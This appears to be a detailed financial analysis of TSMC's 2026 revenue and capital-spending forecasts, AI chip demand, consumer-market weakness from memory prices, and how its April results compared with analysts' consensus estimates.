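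The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the gap. Caution accounts for most of the gap that remained after July 2025, when TSMC could see nearly the whole year. The larger gap from January probably includes real surprise too. The explanations overlap, because tariffs were a real risk in 2025 and TSMC seems to have set a forecast it could meet even if they hurt demand. The damage did not come, and revenue finished well above the forecast.

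"Above 30%" looks like a forecast of the same type. Just before giving it, Wei cited rising component prices and the crisis in the Middle East as reasons for being "prudent in our business planning". He had used nearly the same words in July 2025, October 2025 and January 2026, so they don't show how worried TSMC was in April. A better sign of caution is that the forecast required only 4% growth a quarter in the second half. With factories full and new N2 capacity starting up, TSMC had good reason to expect more, though it may not have known how much more. Full-year growth of 40% would have required second-half revenue of about $96 billion, 15% above the minimum implied by the forecast (calculated). Wei's promise of a better number in July is consistent with either caution or uncertainty.

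### The forecast to 2029

TSMC also has a longer-term growth target. In January 2026, Wei said he expected revenue growth to "approach a 25% CAGR" in US dollars over the five years starting in 2024. A CAGR, or compound annual growth rate, is the constant yearly rate that would take revenue from its starting level to its final one, though actual growth can be faster in some years and slower in others.

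Growth of 25% a year for five years multiplies revenue by 3.05. Starting from $90.1 billion in 2024, revenue would reach about $275 billion in 2029 (calculated). Since Wei said "approach", TSMC presumably expected slightly less.

This was the second January in a row in which TSMC had raised its long-term target. At the start of 2024 the target was 15–20% a year, according to Alpha Spread. A year later, Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings* (2025) reported that TSMC expected an average of 20%. Growth of 20% over the same five years would bring revenue to about $224 billion in 2029, so the latest increase added roughly $50 billion to the implied revenue for that year (calculated). These increases are better evidence of surprise than the annual upgrades, because a company can gain from beating a low forecast within the year but gains less from a low target that nobody can check until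 2029.

The April forecast was above the long-term rate, as growth in 2025 had been. If revenue grew by 30% in 2026, it would need to grow by about 20% a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach $275 billion. If it grew by the 44% that TSMC expected by October, the required rate would fall to about 16% a year (both rates are calculated), roughly half the pace of 2024 and 2025. Either TSMC expects AI spending to slow considerably before the end of the decade, or it will have to raise this target too.

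## How TSMC judged demand from AI, phones and computers

TSMC's forecasts for 2026 and the rest of the decade depend mainly on how much computing AI will need. When C.C. Wei raised the 2026 forecast in April, he cited AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions.

### From AI agents to chips

Wei's argument on TSMC's April call had three steps:

1. Agents use more tokens than chatbots do. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word, that an AI model reads or writes.
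2. More tokens require more computation.
3. More computation requires more chips from the newest nodes.

He gave no figures for these steps. The first is plausible, because an agent that writes software reads files, tries a change, reads the result and tries again, while a chatbot usually answers once. Bruce Lu, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, said on the call that token use had grown faster than expected in the first quarter and asked whether TSMC included it in its forecasts. Wei answered that demand was very strong but did not say whether TSMC counted tokens.

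Rising token use increases the need for chips only if the computation per token does not fall too quickly. Smaller or better-designed models do fewer calculations per token, so token use can double without doubling the need for chips. According to 张 in *台积电法说会*, Wei said in October that wider use of open-source models would make AI more efficient and easier to adopt, which would increase demand for advanced chips. He was assuming that more efficient AI leads to enough extra use to outweigh the drop in computation per token.

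TSMC has the best evidence for the third step because it takes the orders. It normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its planned size, but in April it made an exception for N3, which was then more than three years old. When Wei was asked which products were behind the demand, he said "HPC AI applications". The energy efficiency of newer nodes also matters to data centers with a limited power supply.

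These orders show that customers want leading-edge chips, but not how much of the demand comes from agents. In January, before Wei mentioned agents, he justified a similar outlook by pointing to wider use of AI by consumers, companies and governments. He seems to have cited agents more to explain demand that TSMC could already see than to calculate the new forecast.

### How TSMC estimates demand

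On TSMC's January call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked about fears of an AI bubble. "I'm also very nervous about it," Wei replied, adding that careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He said he had spent three or four months talking to customers and cloud providers. The cloud providers showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and one said AI had helped attract users to its social media. Wei also checked their finances and found them "very rich". He also said AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own factories by 1% or 2%.

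TSMC uses these conversations in a planning system that combines top-down and bottom-up estimates. For the top-down estimate, TSMC starts with the whole market, such as the computing that all AI data centers will need, and works out how many chips it would have to make. For the bottom-up estimate, it adds up what each customer plans to buy. TSMC does not publish either estimate or say how much weight it gives each.

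Adding up customers' plans tends to overstate demand. On TSMC's July call, Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth" because chief executives have to be aggressive. If two rival chip designers each expect to win 60% of a market, their forecasts add up to 120%, and a foundry that built capacity for both would have idle machines whichever of them won. TSMC therefore has to decide how much of the total to believe, and Wei admitted that its judgment "might not be correct".

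TSMC also checks whether customers will be able to use the chips they buy. If a data center opens late, its chips sit in storage, and the buyer may stop ordering until it has used them. In July Wei said TSMC was checking the progress of data centers, including their locations, buildings and server racks. By October it had sent its own teams to the United States to inspect construction and power supplies. Wei said the results were good and the cloud providers were well prepared.

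The inspections are better evidence than the conversations because cloud providers have an interest in persuading TSMC to build more, and a finished building with a power connection is harder to exaggerate than a sales forecast. If demand disappoints, TSMC is left with an empty factory, while the cloud providers can buy chips more easily. One of them told Wei in January that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and that he should not worry about anything else. However, a finished building shows only that its owner can install the chips, not that the owner will earn enough from them to buy the next generation.

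### The AI accelerator forecast

TSMC's only published long-term figure for AI covers what it calls AI accelerators. These are three kinds of data center chip: graphics processors (GPUs), custom AI chips, and controllers for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. They made up a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's revenue in 2025. That is about $21–23 billion, or roughly a third of HPC revenue (calculated, taking "high-teens" as 17–19%).

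In January 2026 Wei forecast that accelerator revenue would grow at a rate approaching the "mid-to-high-fifties" percent a year from 2024 to 2029, up from a previous forecast in the mid-40s. Over five years, revenue would grow 9.5-fold at 57% a year, compared with 6.4-fold at 45% (calculated).

Much of TSMC's expected growth depends on these chips. If accelerator revenue grows by 55–58% a year from its 2025 level, it will reach roughly $120–145 billion in 2029. That would be about half of the $275 billion in total revenue implied by TSMC's long-term target, and the rest of TSMC's revenue would need to grow by only about 7–11% a year (all calculated). The accelerator figure would be lower if growth in 2025 was above the five-year average, because slower growth afterwards would still meet the forecast.

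Wei raised the forecast slightly in April, saying growth was heading "toward higher 50s". Each extra percentage point of yearly growth adds about 3% to 2029 revenue (calculated). In July, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for an update. Wei said demand was "stronger and stronger and stronger" but declined to give a number because it kept rising, so investors knew the published forecast was too low but not by how much.

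The accelerator category leaves out central processing units (CPUs), which run ordinary programs. Charles Shi of Needham asked in April whether TSMC would add them, since AI agents rely heavily on CPUs to run software and coordinate their work. Wei said TSMC could not tell which server CPUs were for AI and which for conventional computing, though it might include them "someday later".

TSMC's accelerator figure therefore understates its dependence on AI, probably by more in 2026 than before. In July Wei described a "resurgence in the role of CPUs" in AI data centers and said that nearly all the companies designing these CPUs were TSMC customers. The figure also excludes networking chips, which move data between processors, and Wei had said in January that AI was driving demand for them. If the AI boom ended, TSMC would lose sales of CPUs and networking chips as well as accelerators.

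CPU demand is not entirely additional revenue for TSMC while its factories are full, because CPUs use the same leading-edge nodes as accelerators and a wafer used for CPUs cannot be used for GPUs. Wei said that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of CPUs and accelerators.

### Phones, PCs and the price of memory

Phones and PCs were the weak part of the outlook. In April Wei said that higher memory prices had made both markets "a little bit softer", especially among price-sensitive buyers, and that the crisis in the Middle East had made the economy more uncertain. In July he cited only "macroeconomics uncertainties" in his prepared remarks on demand, without mentioning the region, but he described consumer markets as "being challenged".

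The AI boom that keeps TSMC's factories busy is also hurting some of its other customers, because memory has become expensive largely as a result of demand from AI data centers. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of available memory capacity. In a forecast reported on 3 December, IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026. It expected phone and PC shipments to fall by about 14% each, and to fall again in 2027.

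TSMC expected to avoid most of the damage because it makes the main chips for most high-end phones, where expensive memory matters less. For illustration, an extra $30 for memory would add 20% to the price of a $150 phone but only 3% to the price of a $1,000 phone. This explanation fits IDC's forecast that sales of phones under $200 would fall by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

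TSMC's results also support the argument. Its smartphone revenue rose 11% in the last quarter of 2025, fell 11% and then 4% in the next two quarters, and rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026. That left third-quarter smartphone revenue about 4% higher than a year earlier in New Taiwan dollars, or about 2% lower in US dollars (calculated from rounded figures). Nearly level revenue was a good result in a shrinking market, though the higher prices of newer chips may have helped. Analysts cited rising smartphone-related orders as one reason for TSMC's record September sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026).

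The effect on PCs is harder to see, because growth in AI can hide a decline in PC chip sales within HPC revenue. Older nodes also showed signs of weak consumer demand. In July Wei said that the only chips in short supply on those nodes were connected with AI, mainly power-management chips and sensors. Demand for other consumer chips was not strong.

TSMC became more cautious about 2027 as the year went on. When an analyst asked in January how memory prices would affect it that year, Wei answered, "For TSMC, no impact." By October, according to 黃 (2026) in *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*, he was planning prudently for 2027 because of the economy and the effect of memory and other component prices on consumer demand. Even demand for high-end phones may suffer if prices keep rising for another year.

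### Doubts about AI orders

When chips are scarce, customers may order more than they need in the hope of getting a larger share, then cancel when supply improves. It is difficult for TSMC's customers to place the same order with two foundries. Wei said in July that it took about five years to develop a product with a new supplier and reach volume production. But customers can still order too many wafers from TSMC itself.

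The shortage gives TSMC some protection against cancelled orders. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank suggested in July that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30–50% greater than supply. Wei would not confirm a figure but called the gap "very big". If demand were 30% above supply, customers could cancel nearly a quarter of their orders before TSMC had spare capacity (calculated). If customers have over-ordered, this protection is weaker than it looks, because they would cancel the excess orders first in a downturn.

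TSMC's October comments on the shortage were somewhat inconsistent. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reported that the company expected even tighter supply in 2027. But according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding while customers were raising their requests.

Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research raised another risk in July, TSMC's increasing dependence on a few large customers. Wei said this was "not our concern" and that many new companies were entering the AI industry. However, two customers already provided 36% of revenue in 2025. New entrants would help if one customer lost sales to another, but much less if cloud providers cut their spending, because most AI chip designers ultimately depend on the same buyers.

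Fontanelli also asked about chip companies that invest in or lend to the buyers of their own chips, and whether TSMC was considering such arrangements. Wei replied that TSMC did not make them. His answer did not cover how many of TSMC's orders depend on financing that its customers provide to their buyers. If a chip designer puts $1 billion into an AI company that spends the money on the designer's chips, TSMC gets a real order, but the next one may depend on another investment. Wei's January finding that the cloud providers were "very rich" does not show how common such orders are, because the companies most likely to need this financing are those that cannot pay from their own cash.

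The evidence on electricity is mixed. In January Wei said the cloud providers had told him they began planning their power supplies five or six years earlier. He said TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, cooling systems and racks, and that it was "so far, so good". In June he listed power, chip capacity, equipment and suppliers among the bottlenecks in AI (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). The same week, he said TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

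Additional chips are useful only if chips are the scarcest part of a data center. If electricity becomes scarcer than chips, faster production at TSMC would add to its customers' stockpiles. TSMC responded in October that its estimate of demand already took into account data center construction, power, and the cloud providers' finances and capital expenditure, and that demand still exceeded supply. Wei had said in July that he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip before then.

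### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much more worried in autumn 2026. When TSMC reported its third-quarter results on 15 October, Asian chip shares were falling sharply. 박 attributed the fall to calls to slow AI development, doubts about returns on AI investment, and fears that rising interest rates would make data centers harder to finance. Deutscher (2026) reported in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* that TSMC's shares fell too, despite its strong results.

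A larger fall followed on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, dropped 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), again cited worries about financing and returns. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow data center construction. The PHLX index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq was about 0.5% below its 5 November close (calculated from the level given in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...*, 2026).

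Share prices can fall without any change in orders because they reflect the profits investors expect over many years, and higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 of profit in ten years is worth about $61 now, but at 6% it is worth about $56, or 9% less. A one-point rise in rates could therefore lower a chip company's value considerably even if it sold as many chips as before.

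In mid-October, TSMC said it saw no sign of slowing demand and forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion. The midpoint was 14% above third-quarter revenue. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking machines, had raised its annual forecasts for the third time earlier that week, according to Morningstar's *AI Demand Extends TSMC's Record Earnings Streak* (2026). ASML's forecasts are further evidence of demand because chipmakers buy its machines to make chips in later years.

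But both companies made their forecasts before the November fall, and TSMC had probably already started making many of the chips it would sell by the end of December. A strong fourth quarter would therefore be weak evidence that the November worries were unjustified. Some of those worries could still affect orders later. Companies that borrow or sell shares to pay for data centers may have to build less when money becomes expensive, and new limits on construction would affect even companies with plenty of cash. TSMC's forecast in January 2027 will be its first since the November fall.

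## Capital spending near the top of $52–56 billion

If AI demand falls in 2028, TSMC will already have paid for the factories it is building to meet that demand. Its capital budget is therefore a better guide to how long it expects the boom to last than its 2026 revenue forecast.

### What the budget pays for

Capital expenditure covers factory buildings, clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) and machines. TSMC (2026) put the 2026 budget at $52–56 billion in its January results release. Wendell Huang gave the budget's percentage split on that day's call and repeated it in July.

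| Use | Share of budget | Amount if the total is $56 billion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processes | 70–80% | $39–45 billion |
| Specialty technologies | About 10% | About $6 billion |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others | 10–20% | $6–11 billion |

Advanced processes are those at 7 nanometers and below. Specialty technologies are mostly older nodes adapted for particular uses, such as the image sensors that TSMC makes at its first factory in Japan. Advanced packaging joins several chips, often a processor and its memory, into one unit. Masks are stencils that carry a chip's circuit pattern.

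Packaging used to take less than 10% of the budget. On TSMC's January call, Huang said that packaging brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and that he expected a low-teens share in 2026. When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July for a separate packaging figure, C.C. Wei replied that TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is, and that test machines had also become scarce. Goldman expects yearly capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, to quadruple from 675,000 wafers in 2025 to 2.73 million in 2027, according to 许's *高盛上调台积电2028年资本开支至980亿美元，AI扩产周期拉长到2032年后*.

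Each new node costs more to equip, so a larger budget does not buy proportionally more wafers. Huang said in January that capacity for A14, the node due in 2028, would cost even more than N2 capacity.

### The path to "towards the high end"

TSMC's capital spending rose 37%, from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. Spending $56 billion in 2026 would be another 37% increase (both percentages are calculated).

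In January, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether TSMC might spend $200 billion over the next three years. Huang said only that the total would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion spent in the previous three. In April he again declined to give a three-year figure, but he pointed out that $56 billion was already more than half of that $101 billion.

The April change was small, because even the top of the range is only $2 billion, or 4%, above the midpoint. On TSMC's April call, Haas Liu of Bank of America asked what had made the company more confident. Wei said that demand was very robust, especially for AI, and that TSMC was trying to "pull in all the equipment" it could. He told another analyst that it was also speeding up clean-room construction.

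Stronger demand can lead TSMC to build more, while an earlier delivery may only change the year of a payment. For example, if a machine arrives in November 2026 instead of February 2027, spending rises in 2026 and falls in 2027. Wei did not say how much of the increase came from earlier deliveries, so the April wording alone was weak evidence that TSMC planned a larger expansion.

### More factories for N3

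TSMC's decision to make an exception and expand N3 was stronger evidence. The company announced three N3 factories in April and a fourth in October. The October dates come from the transcript 张 published.

| Factory | Volume production, as planned in April | As planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Second factory in Arizona | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
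| Second factory in Japan | 2028 | 2028 |
| Another new factory in Tainan | Not announced | First half of 2028 |

TSMC had not originally planned all of these as N3 factories. In January it had not yet settled on the technology for the second Japanese factory, which would depend on customers' needs and market conditions. It also normally saves its land in Taiwan for the newest node, which has to be close to its research staff. TSMC planned to close Fab 2 and Fab 5, two old factories that process smaller wafers, to make room for leading-edge work.

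### Why 2026 spending adds little to 2026 supply

A factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, so one begun in 2026 could add nothing to that year's revenue. When Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked in January whether the new budget would end the shortage in 2027, Wei said that the spending, which was meant for 2028 and 2029, would contribute "almost none" in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027.

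The N3 schedule looks faster than this. The first Tainan factory was due to start volume production within about 14 months of the April announcement, and the second within about 20 months of the October one. TSMC had probably begun construction, or had suitable buildings, before it announced the factories. In Arizona, the building was already complete in January, and TSMC only had to install the machines.

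TSMC's growth in 2026 came from factories it had already paid for. It got more out of them by converting N5 machines in Tainan to N3, raising productivity and shifting work between nodes. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter to 33% in the third, while N5's share fell from 36% to 28%. Since total revenue grew 30% over the same period, N3 revenue rose by roughly 70% and N5 revenue barely changed (calculated, assuming that wafers' share of total revenue stayed the same). N3 revenue grew this quickly before any of the new N3 factories had opened, though higher prices and N3 capacity that TSMC had installed earlier may explain part of the rise.

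Converting N5 machines takes capacity from N5 customers who still need chips, and productivity gains get harder as factories approach their maximum output. Larger increases therefore require new capacity. Yu said in July that TSMC had presented a plan to expand N2 capacity by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied that the figure was now "bigger". In October he expected yearly capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027.

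### Capital intensity

Capital intensity, or capital expenditure divided by revenue, measures how much of its sales TSMC puts back into factories. The percentages below, the 2026 revenue figures and the 2023 spending figure (from the three-year total) are all calculated.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Revenue | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $30 billion | About $69 billion | 44% |
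| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122.4 billion | 33% |
| 2026, April forecast | $56 billion | $159.1 billion (30% growth) | 35% |
| 2026, October forecast | $60–64 billion | $176.3 billion (44% growth) | 34–36% |

The 35% capital intensity in the April row is close to a maximum, because TSMC expected revenue to grow by more than 30% and faster growth would lower the ratio. With 37% growth, a budget of $56 billion would have left capital intensity at its 2025 level.

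Sunny Lin of UBS asked in April how revenue and capital spending would grow over the coming years. Huang said revenue had grown faster than capital spending in the past few years and would continue to do so "if we do our job right". He therefore expected no sudden surge in capital intensity.

His description of the past is correct only if it includes 2024, when revenue rose by about 30% and spending fell slightly. In 2025 spending grew a little faster than revenue, by 37% against 36%. The gap will probably be wider in 2026, because the October budget implies spending growth of 47–56%, against revenue growth of 44% (calculated). His prediction that capital intensity would not surge has been more accurate, since an increase of one to three percentage points still leaves it far below the 2023 level.

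Stable capital intensity during a boom is weak evidence about whether TSMC is building too much. The ratio compares spending with the same year's revenue, but most of the 2026 budget is for chips that TSMC will sell in 2028 or later. If revenue grew by 16% a year after 2026, roughly the pace needed to reach TSMC's long-term target, $62 billion would be about 35% of 2026 revenue but only 26% of 2028 revenue. If revenue instead fell to 20% below its 2026 level, the same spending would be 44% of that lower revenue (all calculated).

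### The budget after April

On 16 July TSMC raised the budget to $60–64 billion, at least $4 billion above the top of the old range. This was much stronger evidence of a larger expansion than April's change was. Morningstar interpreted it as a response to the large cloud companies raising their own 2027 budgets, and increased its forecasts of TSMC's 2026–2030 capital spending by an average of 22%.

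Some of the increase will cover higher machine prices rather than extra capacity. Asked on TSMC's July call what had changed since January, Wei cited rising demand first, then machine prices, but did not say how much each contributed. A hypothetical 5% price rise across a $56 billion plan would add $2.8 billion, nearly half of the $6 billion between $56 billion and the new midpoint.

In October TSMC left the budget unchanged, although it raised its revenue growth forecast to 44%. EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026) linked the decision to an equipment shortage. ASML, one of TSMC's equipment suppliers, had said that its planned capacity would leave some demand unmet in 2027 and 2028. TSMC also acknowledged in October that equipment supply was tight, whereas in July Huang had foreseen no bottlenecks to its expansion. The timing may also explain the decision,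 since with eleven weeks of the year left, TSMC had little time to spend more in 2026.

Spending through September was slower than the budget suggests:

- First quarter: $11.1 billion
- Second quarter: $15.7 billion
- Third quarter: $13.8 billion
- Total for nine months: $40.6 billion (calculated)
- Left for the fourth quarter: $19.4–23.4 billion (calculated)

To reach $60 billion in 2026, the bottom of its range, TSMC would have to spend 24% more in the fourth quarter than in the second, its highest quarter so far in 2026. That would be 43% above the average of the first three quarters, and reaching $64 billion would take a fourth quarter 73% above it. In 2025, fourth-quarter spending of $11.5 billion was only 17% above the average of the first three quarters (all percentages are calculated). The lower half of the range therefore looks more likely than the upper half, and TSMC could fall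 short of the range if deliveries slip into January. A large shortfall would be surprising, because TSMC confirmed the range in mid-October, when it must have known most of its delivery dates.

### Arizona and beyond

TSMC also announced in July that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, bringing its planned total there to $265 billion. The money is for chip factories at N2 and newer nodes and for advanced packaging plants. Wei expected "four or more" additional factories in total.

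The $100 billion is not part of the 2026 budget and has no fixed schedule. Asked whether TSMC would spend it over three years or five, Wei said that TSMC had a plan but that the timing depended on the market and customers' demand. The amount equals about 19 months of spending at the 2026 rate (calculated), so TSMC will presumably spread it over many years alongside its projects in Taiwan.

By October TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction. Its plan for the next several years included 13 leading-edge and packaging factories in Taiwan and five or six factories abroad. Wei said TSMC was also considering sites outside Arizona, including Texas, and was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project led by Elon Musk. He insisted TSMC would have to operate any factory involved.

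Arizona's results were improving despite its higher costs. Bank of America estimated that the site had second-quarter sales of NT$45 billion, about 4% of TSMC's total, and a net profit margin of 38% before subsidies, compared with a loss equal to 90% of sales in 2025 (謝, 2026, *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*). These figures describe one factory that has had time to increase production. In October, Huang still expected margin dilution from overseas factories to widen as more American ones started up.

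### What analysts expect for 2027

TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a figure for spending after 2026. Analysts expected another large increase.

Bank of America based part of its August forecast on TSMC's board approvals for capital spending, which come in batches before the company orders machines. According to 謝, the August batch of $29 billion brought approvals for the first three quarters to 99% above the same period of 2025. Buildings and clean rooms made up 35% of the previous twelve months' approvals, down from an average of 47% in 2024–2025. The bank took this as a sign that TSMC was moving from construction to installing machines, which happens closer to production.

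The board approved another $41 billion in November, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. 金融界 published other estimates in *花旗预计台积电到2027年营收增幅或保持四成以上，明年AI相关营收增长或接近翻倍* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Citi note, and *德银点评台积电(TSM.US)财报* (2026), which covers Deutsche Bank's comments. 许 reported Goldman's forecasts, and 张 reported those of UBS and a Bloomberg survey.

| Forecaster | Month reported (2026) | Forecast for 2027 | Forecast for 2028 |
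|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | August | $78 billion, possibly $80–85 billion | |
| Citi | October | $81 billion | $90 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | October | $85 billion | $98 billion |
| UBS | October | $90 billion | |
| Bloomberg survey average | October | $75 billion | |
| Deutsche Bank | October | $84 billion | |
| Bank of America | November | $83 billion, possibly $80–90 billion | |

These forecasts imply growth of 21–45% from $62 billion in 2026 (calculated). Bank of America's November estimate, published a week after the sharp fall in AI shares, was still higher than its August estimate. The bank put the consensus at about $80 billion, up from $75 billion in its August note.

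Higher forecasts of TSMC's capital spending do not always mean a larger supply of AI chips. Goldman raised its spending forecast for 2027 from $78 billion to $85 billion and for 2028 from $82 billion to $98 billion, but left its forecasts of N3 and N2 capacity unchanged. It attributed the extra spending to more expensive machines and early work on a possible Texas site, which it did not expect to reach volume production until after 2032.

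Goldman's figures can also be used to test Huang's statement. They imply that capital spending will grow by 33% in 2027 (calculated), while Goldman expects revenue to grow by 36.9%. Revenue would then again grow faster than spending, after two years in which it had not.

### Too little or too much

Several analysts worried that TSMC was building too slowly. In April, Lin asked whether TSMC would spend more so customers wouldn't have to turn to competitors. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan noted that Tesla, a TSMC customer, had signed deals with Samsung, and suggested that tight capacity was the main reason. In July he added that a long shortage was not desirable for a market leader.

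Wei's answers were somewhat inconsistent. He told Lin that TSMC planned capacity around customers' demand, not competitors, but three months later he told Hariharan that it considered the competition "every time". He also said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and welcomed alternatives from competitors because they would help TSMC sell more wafers.

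Deutsche Bank focused on Wei's remark in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. It concluded that TSMC meant to leave very little business for Samsung and Intel and would raise spending sharply in both 2027 and 2028. The remark is weak evidence for that forecast, because Wei had already said about packaging in April that "we don't leave any business on the table". The board approvals and the number of factories under construction are stronger evidence.

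Switching foundries takes about five years, so a customer who starts during a shortage may finish just as TSMC's new factories open.

The opposite worry is that demand will disappoint after TSMC has spent the money, because its machines depreciate whether or not customers order chips. If TSMC depreciated the whole $62 billion over five years, roughly the period for its N3 equipment, the yearly charge would be $12.4 billion, or about 7% of 2026 revenue (calculated). The true charge would be lower because buildings last longer than machines. Bank of America expected TSMC's total depreciation to grow by about 20% a year from 2026 to 2028, which higher sales can absorb only while the boom lasts.

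Overbuilding would threaten TSMC's profits more than its survival. In the first nine months of 2026, the company generated about NT$2.4 trillion in cash from operations and put NT$1.29 trillion of it, or 54% (calculated), into capital expenditure. The share was about 57% in 2025, so cash flow had kept up with the larger budget. At the end of September, TSMC held $126 billion in cash and marketable securities, about twice the 2026 budget.

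## How the April figures compared with analysts' expectations

TSMC's first-quarter results and second-quarter forecast both beat analysts' expectations, but its shares fell in New York and Taipei. One likely reason is that investors' hopes had risen above the published consensus by the time TSMC reported.

### The consensus in mid-April

MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing (TSM) to Release Earnings on Thursday* (2026) gave a consensus estimate of $35.47 billion for first-quarter revenue. Lee, Hung and Blanchard (2026), writing for Reuters, compared net profit with an LSEG consensus estimate drawn from 19 analysts. ZeroHedge's *Taiwan Semi Slides Despite Record Results In Warning Sign For Chip Companies* (2026) gave a consensus figure for first-quarter operating margin.

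The other margin figures and the second-quarter revenue figure come from two reports by the financial news service Newsquawk, *TSMC (TSM/2330 TT) Q1 2026 (TWD) Net Income 572.5bln* (2026) and *TSMC (TSM/2330 TT) provides guidance (TWD)* (2026). The second headline wrongly labels TSMC's US dollar forecast as New Taiwan dollars. Newsquawk did not name the provider of its estimates, but its net profit consensus of NT$542.38 billion matches the NT$542.4 billion average that Bloomberg's reporter gave in *TSMC raises 2026 outlook in sign of confidence in AI demand* (Wu, 2026), so its other figures are probably Bloomberg's too.

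Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg quoted a consensus for full-year growth or capital expenditure. The closest substitutes are an early-April forecast by JPMorgan and a July average from Visible Alpha, a data provider owned by S&P Global. *Morgan Stanley* (Zhitong Finance, 2026), a translated article whose headline names the wrong bank, reports JPMorgan's forecast. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) gives Visible Alpha's average.

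| | TSMC, 16 April | Analysts | Source | Difference (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $35.90 billion | $35.47 billion | MarketBeat | +1.2% |
| First-quarter gross margin | 66.2% | 64.5% | Newsquawk | +1.7 points |
| First-quarter operating margin | 58.1% | 55.6% | ZeroHedge | +2.5 points |
| First-quarter net profit | NT$572.5 billion | NT$543.3 billion | LSEG | +5.4% |
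| Second-quarter revenue | $39.0–40.2 billion | $38.1 billion | Newsquawk | +3.9% at the midpoint |
| Second-quarter gross margin | 65.5–67.5% | 64.1% | Newsquawk | +2.4 points at the midpoint |
| Second-quarter operating margin | 56.5–58.5% | 55.3% | Newsquawk | +2.2 points at the midpoint |
| 2026 revenue growth | Above 30% | 35% | JPMorgan only | |
| 2026 capital expenditure | Towards the high end of $52–56 billion | $53.6 billion | Visible Alpha, July | |

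First-quarter revenue was already known by 16 April because TSMC had published its March sales the week before, but the profit was a surprise. LSEG's revenue consensus was NT$1.127 trillion, according to Kaohoon International's *TSMC Reports 58% Jump in Net Income for 1Q26* (2026). Revenue was 0.6% above consensus (calculated), while net profit was 5.4% above its own. Most of the extra profit must have come from lower costs rather than higher sales.

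TSMC's second-quarter margin forecast contained less new information than it appears to in the table. TSMC published it on the same day as its first-quarter gross margin of 66.2%, so analysts had no time to revise their second-quarter forecasts in between. The first-quarter surprise of 1.7 points therefore accounts for most of the 2.4-point gap between TSMC's second-quarter forecast and the analysts' forecasts.

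The revenue forecast was more of a surprise. TSMC forecast sequential growth of about 10%, above the 6–7% consensus reported in the broker KGI's *Greater N3 capacity expansion* (2026).

### Why providers differ

LSEG's figure was a "SmartEstimate", which gives more weight to analysts who have been more accurate, while Bloomberg's was an ordinary average. In April the two net profit estimates were nearly the same, at NT$543.3 billion from LSEG and NT$542.4 billion from Bloomberg. Estimates also change from day to day. LSEG's was NT$542.6 billion three days before the results, according to Reuters' *TSMC likely to book fourth straight quarter of record profit* (2026).

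Currency conversion made a bigger difference than the choice of consensus estimate. Before the results, Parameter (2026) converted TSMC's first-quarter revenue to $35.76 billion, just inside the guided range, while TSMC's own conversion was just above it. The two conversions differ by $0.14 billion, which is more than the gap between MarketBeat's revenue consensus and Parameter's $35.35 billion.

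Earnings per share are also easy to misread, because one TSMC share in New York represents five in Taipei. The reported NT$22.08 per share equals about $3.49 per New York share (calculated), above the consensus figures of $3.26 from MarketBeat and $3.30 from Parameter.

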